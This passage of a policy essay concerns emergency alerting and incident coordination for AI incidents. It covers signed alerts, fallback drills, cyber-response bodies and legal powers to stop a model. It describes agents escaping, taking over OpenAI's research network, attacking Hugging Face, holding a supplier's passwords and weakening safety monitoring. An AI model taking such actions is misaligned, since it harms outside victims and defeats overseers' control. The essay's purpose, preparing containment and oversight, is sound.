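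An abandoned channel can also be dangerous. The people who attacked CodeRED may have taken residents' phone numbers and the contact groups that local agencies had built, which would help anyone send convincing false warnings. Beltrami County told residents to end any communication that claimed to come from CodeRED on the county's behalf. An AI developer that stops using an emergency number should give its partners a similar instruction through a channel they still trust.

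The usual answer to this conflict is to use one signed message format on every channel. The recipient checks the signature, so they do not need to trust the email service, satellite link or courier that delivered the message. Other organisations can also help deliver it. When CodeRED failed, Weld County's *CodeRED Alert System offline; no impacts to 9-1-1* reported that neighbouring Larimer County stood ready to help. With signed messages, even a rival developer could safely pass on an alert for a company that had lost its connection.

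Signing alerts has practical limits. Even the smallest ML-DSA signature would take nearly 20 text messages, all of which would have to arrive. Some messaging programs also replace straight quotation marks with curly ones, which is enough to make a genuine alert fail the signature check.

Every channel now depends on the same keys and checking software, which is a more basic weakness. A lost token or a faulty update could stop signed messages on all of them at once. Beltrami had a similar problem when losing access to the federal gateway cut off its direct route to both phones and broadcasters. An organisation therefore needs at least one method that shares neither the keys nor the software, such as printed challenge cards used on a call to a known number. It should accept this slower method for urgent protective steps, but still wait for a signature before doing anything drastic.

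### Testing the fallback

A backup can stop working without anyone noticing. BeyondMachines' *Nationwide CodeRED emergency alert system Compromised by ransomware gang* reports that police in Great Falls, Montana, were preparing a scheduled alert test when they discovered they had lost CodeRED. Facebook had long practised losing a data centre or a whole region, and it credited those drills with helping it restart safely. But it had never simulated losing the network that connected all its data centres.

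National tests of America's broadcast alerts show the value of testing a backup with the main route switched off. In 2018, with the internet route available, about 96% of participating broadcasters and cable and satellite operators received the test, according to the FCC. In 2019, FEMA used only the older relay from station to station, to see how well alerts would spread without the internet, and the share fell to about 83%. The backup seems to have failed for roughly one participant in eight that the main route would have reached. The share rose to about 89% at the next test, in 2021, which suggests that finding the gaps helped to close them.

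North American electricity companies practise for combined cyber and physical attacks every two years in an exercise called GridEx. About 250 organisations took part in 2023. An exercise of that size can reveal that two companies are counting on the same satellite provider or repair crew, which neither would discover alone. But the organisers announce the dates long in advance and the companies choose how fully to take part, so GridEx is a poor test of whether anybody would answer an unexpected call at night.

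Government exercises on AI incidents have been smaller. CISA held its first in June 2024, with more than 50 specialists from government and industry, and a second that September. The lessons went into a guide to sharing information about AI security incidents, published in January 2025. Both were tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined incident. Such exercises are good for exposing disagreements over who should do what, but they don't test how long it would take to bring people together, because the participants are already in the room.

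CPO Magazine quotes advice to run drills in which the alert system itself has failed. An AI developer could do the same with its cloud providers and a few suppliers, and record:

- how long it takes at night for a named person, rather than an automatic reply, to acknowledge an alert;
- how many numbers on the printed list still reach the right person;
- how long it takes to get everybody on one call without using a company log-in;
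- whether staff catch a forged message that the organisers have included;
- how long a correction takes to reach everyone who received the alert.

The share of night calls answered within ten minutes, along with an explanation of every failure, is more useful than the average response time. If nine calls are answered in two minutes and the tenth takes three hours, the average is about 20 minutes, which is not close to any of the actual times.

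After 20 successful night calls in a row, a channel's true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 successful calls in a row, or 25 years of monthly tests. Showing that two channels fail together less than 0.01% of the time would take about 30,000 tests. No company can establish that by repeated testing, so it has to trace what each channel depends on, including the power supply, carrier, cloud provider, log-in and people, and then deliberately switch off one shared item. A developer could begin by disabling its company log-in for an hour on a quiet weekday and asking the duty officer to reach the hospital supplier.

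## How do cyber responders coordinate, and how far does that carry over to AI?

A developer with a working telephone still has to find the right people to call, most of whom will be strangers. Cyber responders have worked on this problem since November 1988, when a student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, slowed or stopped thousands of computers on the early internet. A friend of the student anonymously posted a warning that explained how to stop the worm. But administrators had disconnected so many machines to protect them that the message took more than a day to reach most readers. Within weeks, the US Defense Department was funding a permanent coordination centre, CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University.

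### Whom a responder can call

Most countries now have a national response team, which takes reports, warns likely victims and gives technical advice. In the United States this is CISA's job. National teams find each other, and the teams at companies and universities, through the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which was founded in 1990 and has more than 800 member teams in over 100 countries. Two existing members must sponsor a new team, and a sponsor normally visits its offices. A member who receives a call can therefore look up the caller in a directory of teams that others have checked. FIRST cannot make anyone answer, and teams can be removed from the directory for political reasons. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members.

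Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) each serve one industry, such as banking, electricity or health care. When a member reports an attack, the centre's staff can remove the member's name and send the useful details to the other members. A hospital supplier that belonged to the health sector's centre could ask its staff whether the stranger on the telephone was genuine.

CERT/CC is a neutral coordinator between people who find software flaws and the companies that must fix them. It works out whose products contain a flaw, contacts those companies, and sets a date for publishing it, by default 45 days after it first tries to reach them. Until then, everyone involved is supposed to keep the details private, because attackers could use them before a fix is ready.

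### How far a message may travel

Responders mark messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that FIRST maintains. British officials devised it in the early 2000s so that companies would share sensitive details without fearing that recipients would pass them on. The table applies the current version, from 2022, to the developer's 02:00 alert.

| Label | Who else may see the message | What the supplier's night operator could do |
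|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody | Act alone, without telling even the colleague who controls the accounts |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Ask that colleague to cancel the passwords |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need to know | Also warn the hospitals |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not on public channels | Also tell other medical suppliers |
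| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Publish it |

A nervous developer might choose RED because it sounds safest, but that would prevent the operator from getting the passwords cancelled. AMBER would suit this alert much better. WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing centre, gave its bulletin *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) the least restrictive label, CLEAR, because it only describes a public announcement.

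The labels depend on recipients' goodwill. They do not encrypt anything or show who sent the message, and the only usual penalty for ignoring one is that people stop sharing information. An AI assistant with access to the operator's mailbox can read a RED message as easily as any other.

### When governments act together

The US government grades cyber incidents from 0 to 5. A level 3 incident is likely to have a demonstrable effect on areas such as public health, national security or the economy, and a level 5 incident is an imminent threat to lives, government stability or wide-scale essential services. Incidents at level 3 or above count as "significant" and can lead to a joint response. The scale works well when responders can estimate the damage. At 02:14 the developer knows only that its agents hold two passwords. That might justify a low grade, but the developer cannot tell what the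 agents will do next.

Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in July 2016, says who leads the response. The White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), the text of the directive, divides the work into three parts:

- the FBI leads the investigation, which includes finding other victims;
- the Department of Homeland Security, now acting through CISA, helps victims to protect and repair their systems;
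- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence through its cyber threat centre.

CISA (2024), in a draft update of the national response plan, counts the affected organisation's own response as a fourth part.

For a significant incident, the agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which can also include companies, state governments and foreign counterparts. White House committees can order one, and any two of the agencies that regularly take part can ask for one. The directive requires a group when the incident affects infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic. The government set one up in December 2020, after Russian spies entered federal networks through updates to SolarWinds' software. A group gives its members no new powers, and each agency keeps control of its own staff and equipment.

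Under the directive, federal responders "generally will defer to affected entities" on telling other companies and the public. That is fair to a company that criminals have robbed, but it could cause trouble in an AI incident. A developer whose agents have escaped may be both a victim and the source of the danger, as OpenAI was in July 2026 when its agents took over part of its own research network. If officials treated the developer as the affected entity, they might let it decide when the hospital supplier learned about the passwords. The supplier is also an affected entity, but it does not know that yet, so it cannot ask for anything.

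The directive may also be out of date. PYMNTS, citing Nextgov, reported that the Trump administration planned to review it alongside a new cyber strategy. The intelligence office announced in August 2025 that it would merge its cyber threat centre into other parts of the office, so one of the three leading bodies may no longer exist in the form the directive describes.

The European Union's member states adopted a Cyber Blueprint in June 2025, which describes who should do what in a crisis. National response teams exchange technical details through one network. Senior crisis officials use another, called EU-CyCLONe, to compare the effects in different countries and prepare decisions for ministers. An incident counts as large-scale if it is too much for one country to handle or significantly affects at least two. Under the Blueprint, governments and EU bodies should also agree on secure communication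 tools that work with one another. The Blueprint is a non-binding recommendation, but the two networks have a legal basis in the NIS2 directive of 2022.

Developers report serious AI incidents to the EU's AI Office, but the two networks consist mainly of cybersecurity authorities. Someone in the AI Office would therefore have to recognise that a report described a cyber emergency and pass it on to the networks.

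### Log4j: a secret that lasted two weeks

Log4j is free software that other programs use to record events. In November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud noticed that it treated some of the text it recorded as instructions. An attacker could type a certain line into a website's search box or the chat window of the game *Minecraft*, and the computer that recorded the line would fetch and run the attacker's program.

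The engineer emailed the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j, on 24 November. This was the accepted route, and it reached the people who could write a fix. They wrote it in a public code repository, as open-source projects do, so anyone watching closely could have guessed what they were repairing. Around 8 December the engineer wrote again to say that people in Chinese security chat groups were discussing the flaw, and asked the volunteers to hurry. Working attack code was public on 9 December, and the volunteers released their fix within about a day. Cloudflare, a company that handles a large share of web traffic, later found an attempted attack dated 1 December.

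Most governments and companies therefore heard of the flaw at about the same time as the attackers. They then struggled mainly to find it, because Log4j was inside thousands of other products and few organisations had a list of the components in their software. CISA set up a public catalogue of affected products that anyone could add to, and on 17 December ordered federal agencies to act. The first fix was incomplete, so administrators had to update again, in some cases three times before the end of the month. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes the response as a massive effort lasting many months. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on it, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company experts that studied the case. The board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw,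 which suggests the effort was worthwhile.

China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months, reportedly because the company had not told the ministry promptly, although its engineer had told the people best placed to fix the problem. Chinese rules give companies two days to report such flaws to the state. A developer in an AI incident could face the same conflict if a regulator expected to be told before the victim.

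The Cyber Safety Review Board would have been an obvious body to study the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

### CrowdStrike: a fault that its maker fixed in 78 minutes

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to customers' Windows computers. The update made CrowdStrike's program look for a 21st value when it had only 20, so the program tried to read memory it wasn't allowed to access, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, but Microsoft estimates that it had already disabled about 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and emergency call centres in several American states had trouble answering calls.

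Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it but could not fix the ones that had crashed. Somebody had to restart most of those by hand and delete a file. Many had encrypted disks that needed a long recovery key, and some companies kept those keys on servers that had crashed too.

CrowdStrike told its customers before the public. It sent them an alert with repair instructions at about 05:30, but posted the details on a support site that required a log-in. Many administrators shared information on Reddit instead, and some could not easily log in to anything. Other people had to guess whether they were seeing a cyberattack, a fault at CrowdStrike or a problem at Microsoft, whose cloud service had suffered an unrelated outage a few hours earlier. At about 09:45, more than five and a half hours after the update, CrowdStrike's chief executive said publicly that it was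 not an attack. Meanwhile, criminals registered web addresses that looked like CrowdStrike's and offered fake repairs, at least one of which contained malware. Customers needed a signed message that they could read without logging in and pass on to anyone.

CrowdStrike's failure resembles an AI incident more closely than Log4j does. The source was a known company that wanted to help and understood its own product. It stopped the cause quickly, but that did not undo the harm. If the developer in the 02:00 case paused its agents within minutes, the supplier would still have to find out which orders the agents had changed.

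### Who is there to answer now?

Most American plans depend on CISA, which had lost nearly 1,000 staff, about a third of the total, by the middle of 2025, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026). CISA announced in March 2026 that it would hire more than 300 people, but the president's 2027 budget proposed eliminating nearly 900 more posts. The secretary of homeland security told Congress that rebuilding would take about a year once the Senate confirmed a new director. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) puts the proposed budget cut at up to $707 million and attributes the hostility toward CISA to Trump's anger over a former director's statements about the 2020 election. The members of Congress asked for an audit because, they said, little is known about how the losses have affected CISA's services.

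In March 2025 the administration abruptly ended the council through which infrastructure companies and officials had met in private, Smart Cities Dive reports. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, which CISA manages, arrived at the start of July 2026. CyberScoop reports that key meetings will be exempt from public transparency laws, which should make frank discussion easier. But the new charter omits the old one's liability protections. In Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, the centre's chief security officer explains that executives had relied on those protections when they discussed their organisations' weaknesses.

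The sharing centre for state and local governments lost its federal funding in 2025 and now relies on membership fees. It is taking part in a trial of OpenAI's technology for finding weaknesses and deciding which to fix first, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). Many local governments have fewer than five security staff, so the help may be valuable. But if OpenAI's own agents caused the next incident, the centre might have to stop using the tools just when its members needed advice.

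### The law that protects sharing, and its limits

American companies share details of attacks under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the law protects companies from antitrust claims and from lawsuits over the sharing, and exempts the details they share from disclosure laws. In return, companies must remove personal information from them.

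Congress has let the cyber threat-sharing law lapse twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). It is due to expire again on 11 December 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035 through the annual defence bill. A long extension has support in both parties. The obstacle is Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee and wants the bill to bar officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

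Even if in force, the law would help only partly with an AI incident. It covers technical signs of an attack, such as the name of the server the agents are working from. It protects a developer only for sharing this information, so a supplier could still sue the developer for damage its agents had done. That risk would probably worry the developer's lawyers most. According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that experts named uncertainty over liability as a main reason companies hesitate to share what they know about AI tools.

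The act does not mention AI. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange such information. He told Roll Call that the act's definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). He would still update them to include, for example, distillation attacks, in which somebody copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

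### What exists for AI

The playbook that CISA (2025) published after its AI exercises covers attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them. It explains what to report, what legal protections apply and what CISA will do with a report. Taking part is voluntary. The playbook is a sensible extension of cyber practice, but it was designed mainly for companies whose AI systems have been attacked, and it gives less help when a company's own system is carrying out the attack.

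In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC, a centre for sharing information about threats to AI security. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Homeland Security was to set it up with the Commerce Department's AI centre and the National Cyber Director's office. Seven months later the plan was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue", and a CISA official told reporters that he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre, had argued from the start for using existing centres, in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. These centres already have members, staff and working hours, and the hospital supplier is far more likely to belong to one of them than to a new body for AI companies. But few of their members can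 explain why a model is behaving as it is. A small centre for developers could pass its warnings through the existing ones, so it would not have to recruit every possible victim.

The government has since shifted its effort to Gold Eagle, a Treasury-run clearinghouse it opened in 2026. Gold Eagle collects reports of software flaws that AI tools have found and decides which need fixing first. CyberScoop reports that it uses a platform developed with the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC. Gold Eagle could help with another flaw like Log4j, but a report that agents have escaped and hold a supplier's passwords is a different kind of message and can't wait in a queue of software flaws.

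The White House also has an AI task force, which met on 12 November 2026 to discuss national standards for developers' incident reports and ways for infrastructure companies to report attacks without fearing legal consequences, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). CISA has been absent from public discussions of the task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could have trouble dealing with infrastructure operators without CISA, whose existing contacts are more important to an emergency channel than another committee.

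The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, announced in March 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in advanced models. The members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This is probably the closest thing to an ISAC for AI, and it includes three of the largest cloud providers. The signatories did not include Hugging Face or the hospitals, suppliers and government agencies that agents might enter. The public cannot judge how quickly members tell one another about an incident, because the exchanges are confidential.

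*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), from the American policy institute RAND, goes further. It argues that developers and governments should agree beforehand on warning signs, when a developer must escalate, and how to contain a system. Michael Vermeer, also of RAND, examined what governments could do about an AI system that had already spread across the world's computers. The options included shutting down the internet and disabling electronics with a high-altitude nuclear explosion. These would do enormous damage and might still fail, which is a strong reason to focus on the first few hours.

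*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes a centre to combine intelligence on AI threats. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure with CISA as the lead agency, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). Designation would matter because, under the 2016 directive, the agency responsible for an affected industry joins the coordination group, and AI is not on the directive's list of industries. Homeland Security could probably treat AI developers as part of the information technology industry, but officials should settle that before an incident.

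### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Hugging Face could not tell for days whose agents had attacked it, and OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. Victims of ordinary hacking often cannot identify their attackers either, and commonly learn of an intrusion from someone else, weeks after it began. Companies keep quiet about both AI and cyber incidents because they fear lawsuits. Cyber responders' directories, labels and habits of private warning were developed for these problems and need little change for AI incidents.

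In an AI incident, unlike a cyberattack, the source of the danger can usually help responders. A developer whose agents have escaped can name the machines they are using, hand over their records and often stop them. A hacker hides, so responders to a cyberattack spend much of their time reconstructing what a developer may already have on file. The 2016 directive and CISA's playbook both assume that the first report will usually come from a victim, but a channel for AI incidents should make it easy for the developer to call first.

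Stopping a model can also be much simpler than repairing software. Thousands of organisations had to fix the Log4j flaw, and most had to find it in their systems first. A developer that runs its own model may need only its own staff and two or three cloud providers to stop it. This advantage disappears if someone has stolen the model's weights or the developer has published them, because other people can then run copies that the developer cannot stop. Every likely victim would then have to protect itself, much as with Log4j.

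The appropriate period of secrecy also differs. Keeping a newly found flaw secret for 45 days protects everyone if nobody is exploiting it, but once agents hold a company's passwords, secrecy protects only the agents. Developers already know how to report a flaw privately to the product's maker, as OpenAI did in July 2026. For live incidents, they need a default of telling the possible victim first and the wider community later.

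Competition is the hardest difference to overcome. A criminal who robs one bank will probably try others, so banks gain from warning each other and lose little by it. A few AI companies hold most of the evidence about how advanced agents misbehave, and they compete for the same customers and staff. A detailed account of an incident could reveal how a company trains its models or give rivals material for their sales pitches. Antitrust law is another obstacle, because the 2015 act protects companies that share signs of an attack but does not clearly protect rivals that agree to suspend their models together.

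A neutral coordinator could reduce the problem by comparing evidence that the companies do not want to show one another. Each company would send it hashes of the server and account names found in an investigation, and the coordinator would tell two companies when they had submitted the same one. A match could have connected OpenAI's and Hugging Face's investigations without either company having to open its files. Hashing alone would not keep such lists secret, however. There are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in minutes and look for matches. The companies would have to mix a secret key into the hashes or trust the coordinator with the originals, either of which is easier than trusting a competitor.

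### Does informal trust do most of the work?

Sceptics argue that personal acquaintance matters more than formal bodies. In a crisis, they say, an engineer calls somebody they have worked with, and the official group learns later what the two did. The response to the Conficker worm, which infected millions of computers from November 2008, supports this view. Volunteers from security companies, universities and internet registries formed a working group without waiting for any government. They registered the web addresses the worm would contact for instructions before its makers could. When the makers increased the list to 50,000 new addresses a day, the group persuaded registries in more than 100 countries to help.

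The lapses of the sharing law also suggest that its legal protections are not essential. If they were, sharing should have dropped sharply, but Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing during the year without a long-term extension. AI developers may be even better able to rely on personal relationships, because there are few of them and their researchers often have former colleagues at rival companies.

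But Conficker also shows the limits of a volunteer group. The group cut the worm off from its makers, yet millions of computers stayed infected, many for years, because nobody was responsible for getting their owners to clean them. Daniel's evidence comes mostly from companies that already shared information, and he said the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting. Many of the parties in an AI incident will be new, such as the Australian officials in charge of the Medicare portal or the night operator at a hospital supplier, and they are unlikely to have a personal contact at the developer.

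Personal networks also weaken faster than they seem to. When a third of CISA's staff left, companies lost contacts whose mobile numbers they had saved. An engineer who calls a friend at a rival company may also be breaking a confidentiality agreement, and the friend can no longer be sure that the voice is really the engineer's.

The sceptics are right that a directory of strangers is a poor substitute for people who have worked together, and that nobody can create trust during an emergency. Under FIRST's sponsorship rule, two members who know a team personally vouch for it, and hundreds of others can then use its entry. A developer could do the same by asking a cloud provider that works with a supplier every week to vouch for the supplier's night desk. In return, the developer would give the supplier its own number.

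## Who may send an alert, and who may order action?

A supplier that can reach the developer's night desk still depends on what the person who answers is allowed to do. When a flood hit Kerr County, Texas, on 4 July 2025, the officials with the most authority to warn residents were asleep, and the people who were awake had to ask permission to send a warning.

### An alert that needed a supervisor

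The flood killed 119 people in the county, according to The Texas Tribune. At 4:22 a.m., a firefighter asked the county's dispatchers to send a CodeRED alert telling residents of Hunt, a riverside community, to find higher ground. CodeRED is the service that a cyberattack disabled four months later. KSAT (2025), a San Antonio television station, obtained a recording in which a dispatcher replied, "We have to get that approved with our supervisor."

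| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:14 | The National Weather Service issues a flash flood warning |
| 2:53 | A riverside inn reports water coming over the bank |
| 3:30 | A family on a roof asks for a rescue by air |
| 3:57 | Callers at Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp, ask for evacuation |
| 4:22 | The firefighter asks for the CodeRED alert |
| 4:23 | A sergeant approves it, by the sheriff's account |
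| 4:40 | The alert reaches 1,113 subscribers, according to records the Tribune obtained |
| 5:01 | The alert goes out, by the sheriff's account |
| 5:34 | The earliest alert in the records KSAT has seen |

The approval therefore seems to have taken one minute. The alert went out 17, 38 or 71 minutes later, depending on which record is right. *Kerr County has new flood sirens* (Satija and Grunau, 2026) still attributes the delay to the wait for a supervisor. The one-minute figure comes from the sheriff, whose office was under heavy criticism, but his explanation for the rest of the delay is plausible. Two dispatchers were on duty, and between 4:22 and 5:01 they handled 19 calls and 168 radio messages, or one every 12 or 13 seconds, according to the timeline in Ligon's *Kerr County officials give timeline of emergency response to flooding*. The firefighter could see the danger but had to rely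 on the dispatchers to send the alert, and they had no time.

When the firefighter asked for an alert, more than three hours had passed since the Weather Service's warning. Camp Mystic was already flooding, so even an instant approval would have come too late for many of the people there. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported from a legislative hearing that the county's chief executive was asleep at a house near Austin, the emergency coordinator was ill in bed, and the sheriff slept until about 4:20. Nobody had appointed a deputy for the coordinator. In neighbouring Kendall County, the coordinator had an "uneasy feeling", stayed up to watch the weather, and opened the emergency centre at 4 a.m.

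### Four ways to assign the decision

Kerr County relied on a few senior people. American nuclear command relies on the president, who alone may order the use of nuclear weapons and needs nobody else's agreement. But a military aide with the necessary equipment stays near the president at all times, so nobody has to find the president before a decision can be made. The arrangement offers little protection against a president who is mistaken or unwell. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary during Richard Nixon's last days in office, later said he had told commanders to check with him before acting on unusual orders, though he had no clear legal power to stop one.

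Nuclear launches require two-person approval further down the chain of command. Two officers in a missile launch centre must turn their keys together, which keeps one rogue officer from launching anything. They check that the order is authentic but do not judge whether it is wise. A cloud provider that required two employees to carry out a shutdown order would get the same protection against a rogue employee, but would not learn whether the developer had good reason for the order. Hawaii adopted two-person approval after its false missile alert, which requires both people to be available.

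Another option is to delegate authority in advance. Records published by the National Security Archive show that President Eisenhower authorised certain commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. This reduced the risk that the president's death would prevent a response, but it increased the risk that a commander would misread a crisis. Weather forecasters use delegation more safely. A forecaster on shift can issue a flash flood warning without waking a superior, as one did for Kerr County at 1:14.

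Finally, a machine can send an alert without human approval. When the river flooded again in July 2026, six sirens belonging to a private company, River Sentry, detected high water and sounded. According to Axios' *Sirens put to work as Texas Hill Country again slammed with floods* (2026), the company said that residents and campers left immediately and that it told the county's dispatchers afterwards. Officials confirmed only two deaths in that flood, but the sirens deserve only part of the credit, because the water rose in stages instead of all at once (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

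Sirens that a person must activate can sound too late. According to times reported by KSAT (2025), volunteers in Comfort, downstream, sounded their sirens at 10:52 on the morning of the 2025 flood, seven minutes after the river had crested. Many people still credit those sirens with saving lives, though phone alerts had gone out hours earlier and may have done more.

| Who decides | Speed | Likely error | Likely abuse |
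|---|---|---|---|
| One senior person | Minutes if someone can always reach them, otherwise hours | One person's misjudgement | Orders given for personal or political reasons |
| Two people together | As slow as the slower of the two | Both believe the same false data | One of them blocks a necessary step |
| A duty officer under written conditions | Minutes at any hour | The conditions do not fit the case | A forger deceives the officer |
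| A monitoring system | Seconds | A faulty sensor or detector | An attacker imitates the trigger |

A duty officer is the best choice for most early steps in an AI incident, provided that the written conditions are facts the officer can check. An officer can check whether "an agent holds a password belonging to another organisation", but would have to find an executive to decide whether "a serious incident has occurred". The officer also needs a deputy and enough time to act, which Kerr County's dispatchers did not have.

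### What should a machine do alone?

Automatic action is easiest to justify when a mistake does little harm and people can undo it quickly. Japan's high-speed railway brakes its trains automatically when instruments detect a strong earthquake, because a false alarm only delays passengers. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes when the main share index falls 7% in a day. The pause gives people time to think, and trading resumes unless someone decides otherwise.

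For an AI developer, the same test gives different answers for steps that may look similar on a control panel.

| Step | What it takes to undo | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the agents' logs to separate storage | Delete the copy | The monitor |
| Pause an internal test | Restart it and lose some computing time | The monitor |
| Cancel credentials that the developer issued to its agents | Issue new ones | The monitor |
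| Pause agents that are working for customers | Restart them and repair half-finished jobs | The duty officer |
| Withdraw a model from every customer | Restore the service, though some customers' losses will be permanent | Two named people |
| Stop a cloud account that other services share | Restart each service, perhaps over many hours | Two named people, after consulting the provider |
| Wipe machines or delete a model | Nothing can undo it | Executives, after independent confirmation |

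Even a pause may not be fully reversible. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave some in the old system and some in the new. Developers should test what happens when they interrupt each kind of job before they let a monitor interrupt it.

The agents must also be unable to change the monitor or its rules. OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring in two cases in 2026. If the duty officer relies on an automatic stop that the agents can switch off, having it is worse than having no automatic stop.

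### Four separate rights

Emergency plans often give a person "authority" over an incident without saying what for. Besides the rights to send alerts and to give orders, an AI developer and its partners would need to assign two others:

- The right to request lets someone ask for a particular step, such as suspending an account. The recipient may refuse.
- The right to stand down lets someone end a measure or declare that the danger has passed.

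The developer's duty officer can alert the hospital supplier and ask it to cancel two passwords, but has no right to order the cancellation. The supplier should make that decision because it knows which deliveries depend on those accounts. The developer can order a cloud provider to stop the developer's own machines, because the contract gives customers that right.

Standing down needs its own rule because the person who ordered a shutdown may be too embarrassed to reverse it, or may be under pressure from customers to reverse it too soon. It would be better for a second senior person, who has seen evidence from outside the agents' own logs, to approve the restart. Each organisation should also decide for itself when its systems are safe. For example, a developer can tell the supplier that the agents have stopped, but only the supplier can decide to resume automatic deliveries.

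### Should many people be able to raise an alert?

The person who notices an incident first will often be junior. A firefighter saw the water in Hunt, and ordinary staff saw OpenAI's agents using a message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A mistaken private alert also does little harm, so people can send one on weak evidence. These are good reasons to let any engineer on shift alert a possible victim, while letting only a few people order a shutdown.

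One objection is that an alert can become an order in practice. A hospital supplier that ignored a developer's warning and then lost patient data would look negligent in court, so its lawyers may tell it to act on every alert, however weak the evidence. If fifty engineers can send alerts, any one of them can in effect interrupt the supplier's business.

Open alerting also creates more credentials to steal and more chances for contradictory messages. Two engineers who each know part of what happened might tell the supplier different things within ten minutes. Officials may also hold back for fear of needless alarm, whatever the rule is. Kerr County officials said they had been reluctant to "cry wolf" in 2025, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress (2026).

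These objections justify limiting what an alert may contain, but not requiring a manager's approval to send it. An engineer's alert should go to named contacts at the organisations the evidence concerns, state how certain the engineer is, and recommend only steps that are easy to undo. The duty officer should receive a copy and handle everything after the first message, so that the supplier has one person to talk to. Contracts could also specify that a recipient who took the recommended first steps has acted reasonably, which would reduce the pressure to do more.

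The right to issue public warnings should stay with a few trained officials, because a warning can't be fully taken back. Anyone should be able to request one, and the plan should set a deadline for an official to answer. In Kerr County, the firefighter who requested an alert had no way to tell whether it had gone out.

### Who can lawfully stop a model today?

The developer can legally act fastest, because it controls its own accounts and can stop its own model within minutes. Its cloud provider is next. Amazon's standard customer agreement, for example, lets it suspend a customer immediately on notice if the customer's use poses a security risk to others. But a large AI developer usually negotiates its own contract, and the provider may own part of the developer or earn billions of dollars from it, so a night manager would want to be very sure before suspending the developer.

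Governments have broader powers but would generally use them more slowly. The times below are rough estimates, because nobody has used most of these powers against an AI model.

| Who | Legal basis | How soon it could work | What is untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Control of its own machines | Minutes | Whether night staff would stop a profitable service |
| A cloud provider | Its contract with the developer | Minutes to hours | Suspending a very large AI customer |
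| The European Commission | Article 93 of the AI Act | Days, perhaps sooner in an emergency | Any withdrawal or recall, and any use against an internal test |
| The US president | The Communications Act of 1934 | Hours to days | Whether it covers data centres and online services |
| The US president | The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 | Hours to days | Use against an American developer's accident |
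| American courts | A temporary restraining order | Hours to days | Which legal claim would fit |
| A state governor | State emergency law | Hours to days | Use against software |

#### The European Commission

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Under *Article 93*, it may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before making the request, but does not have to.

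The AI Act also gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general product safety rules. An authority must normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before acting, but in an urgent case it can act first and hear the company afterwards. On paper, then, the Commission could act within a day. A national regulator that spotted the danger would have to ask the Commission to use these powers, which belong exclusively to the Commission under *Article 88, EU AI Act*.

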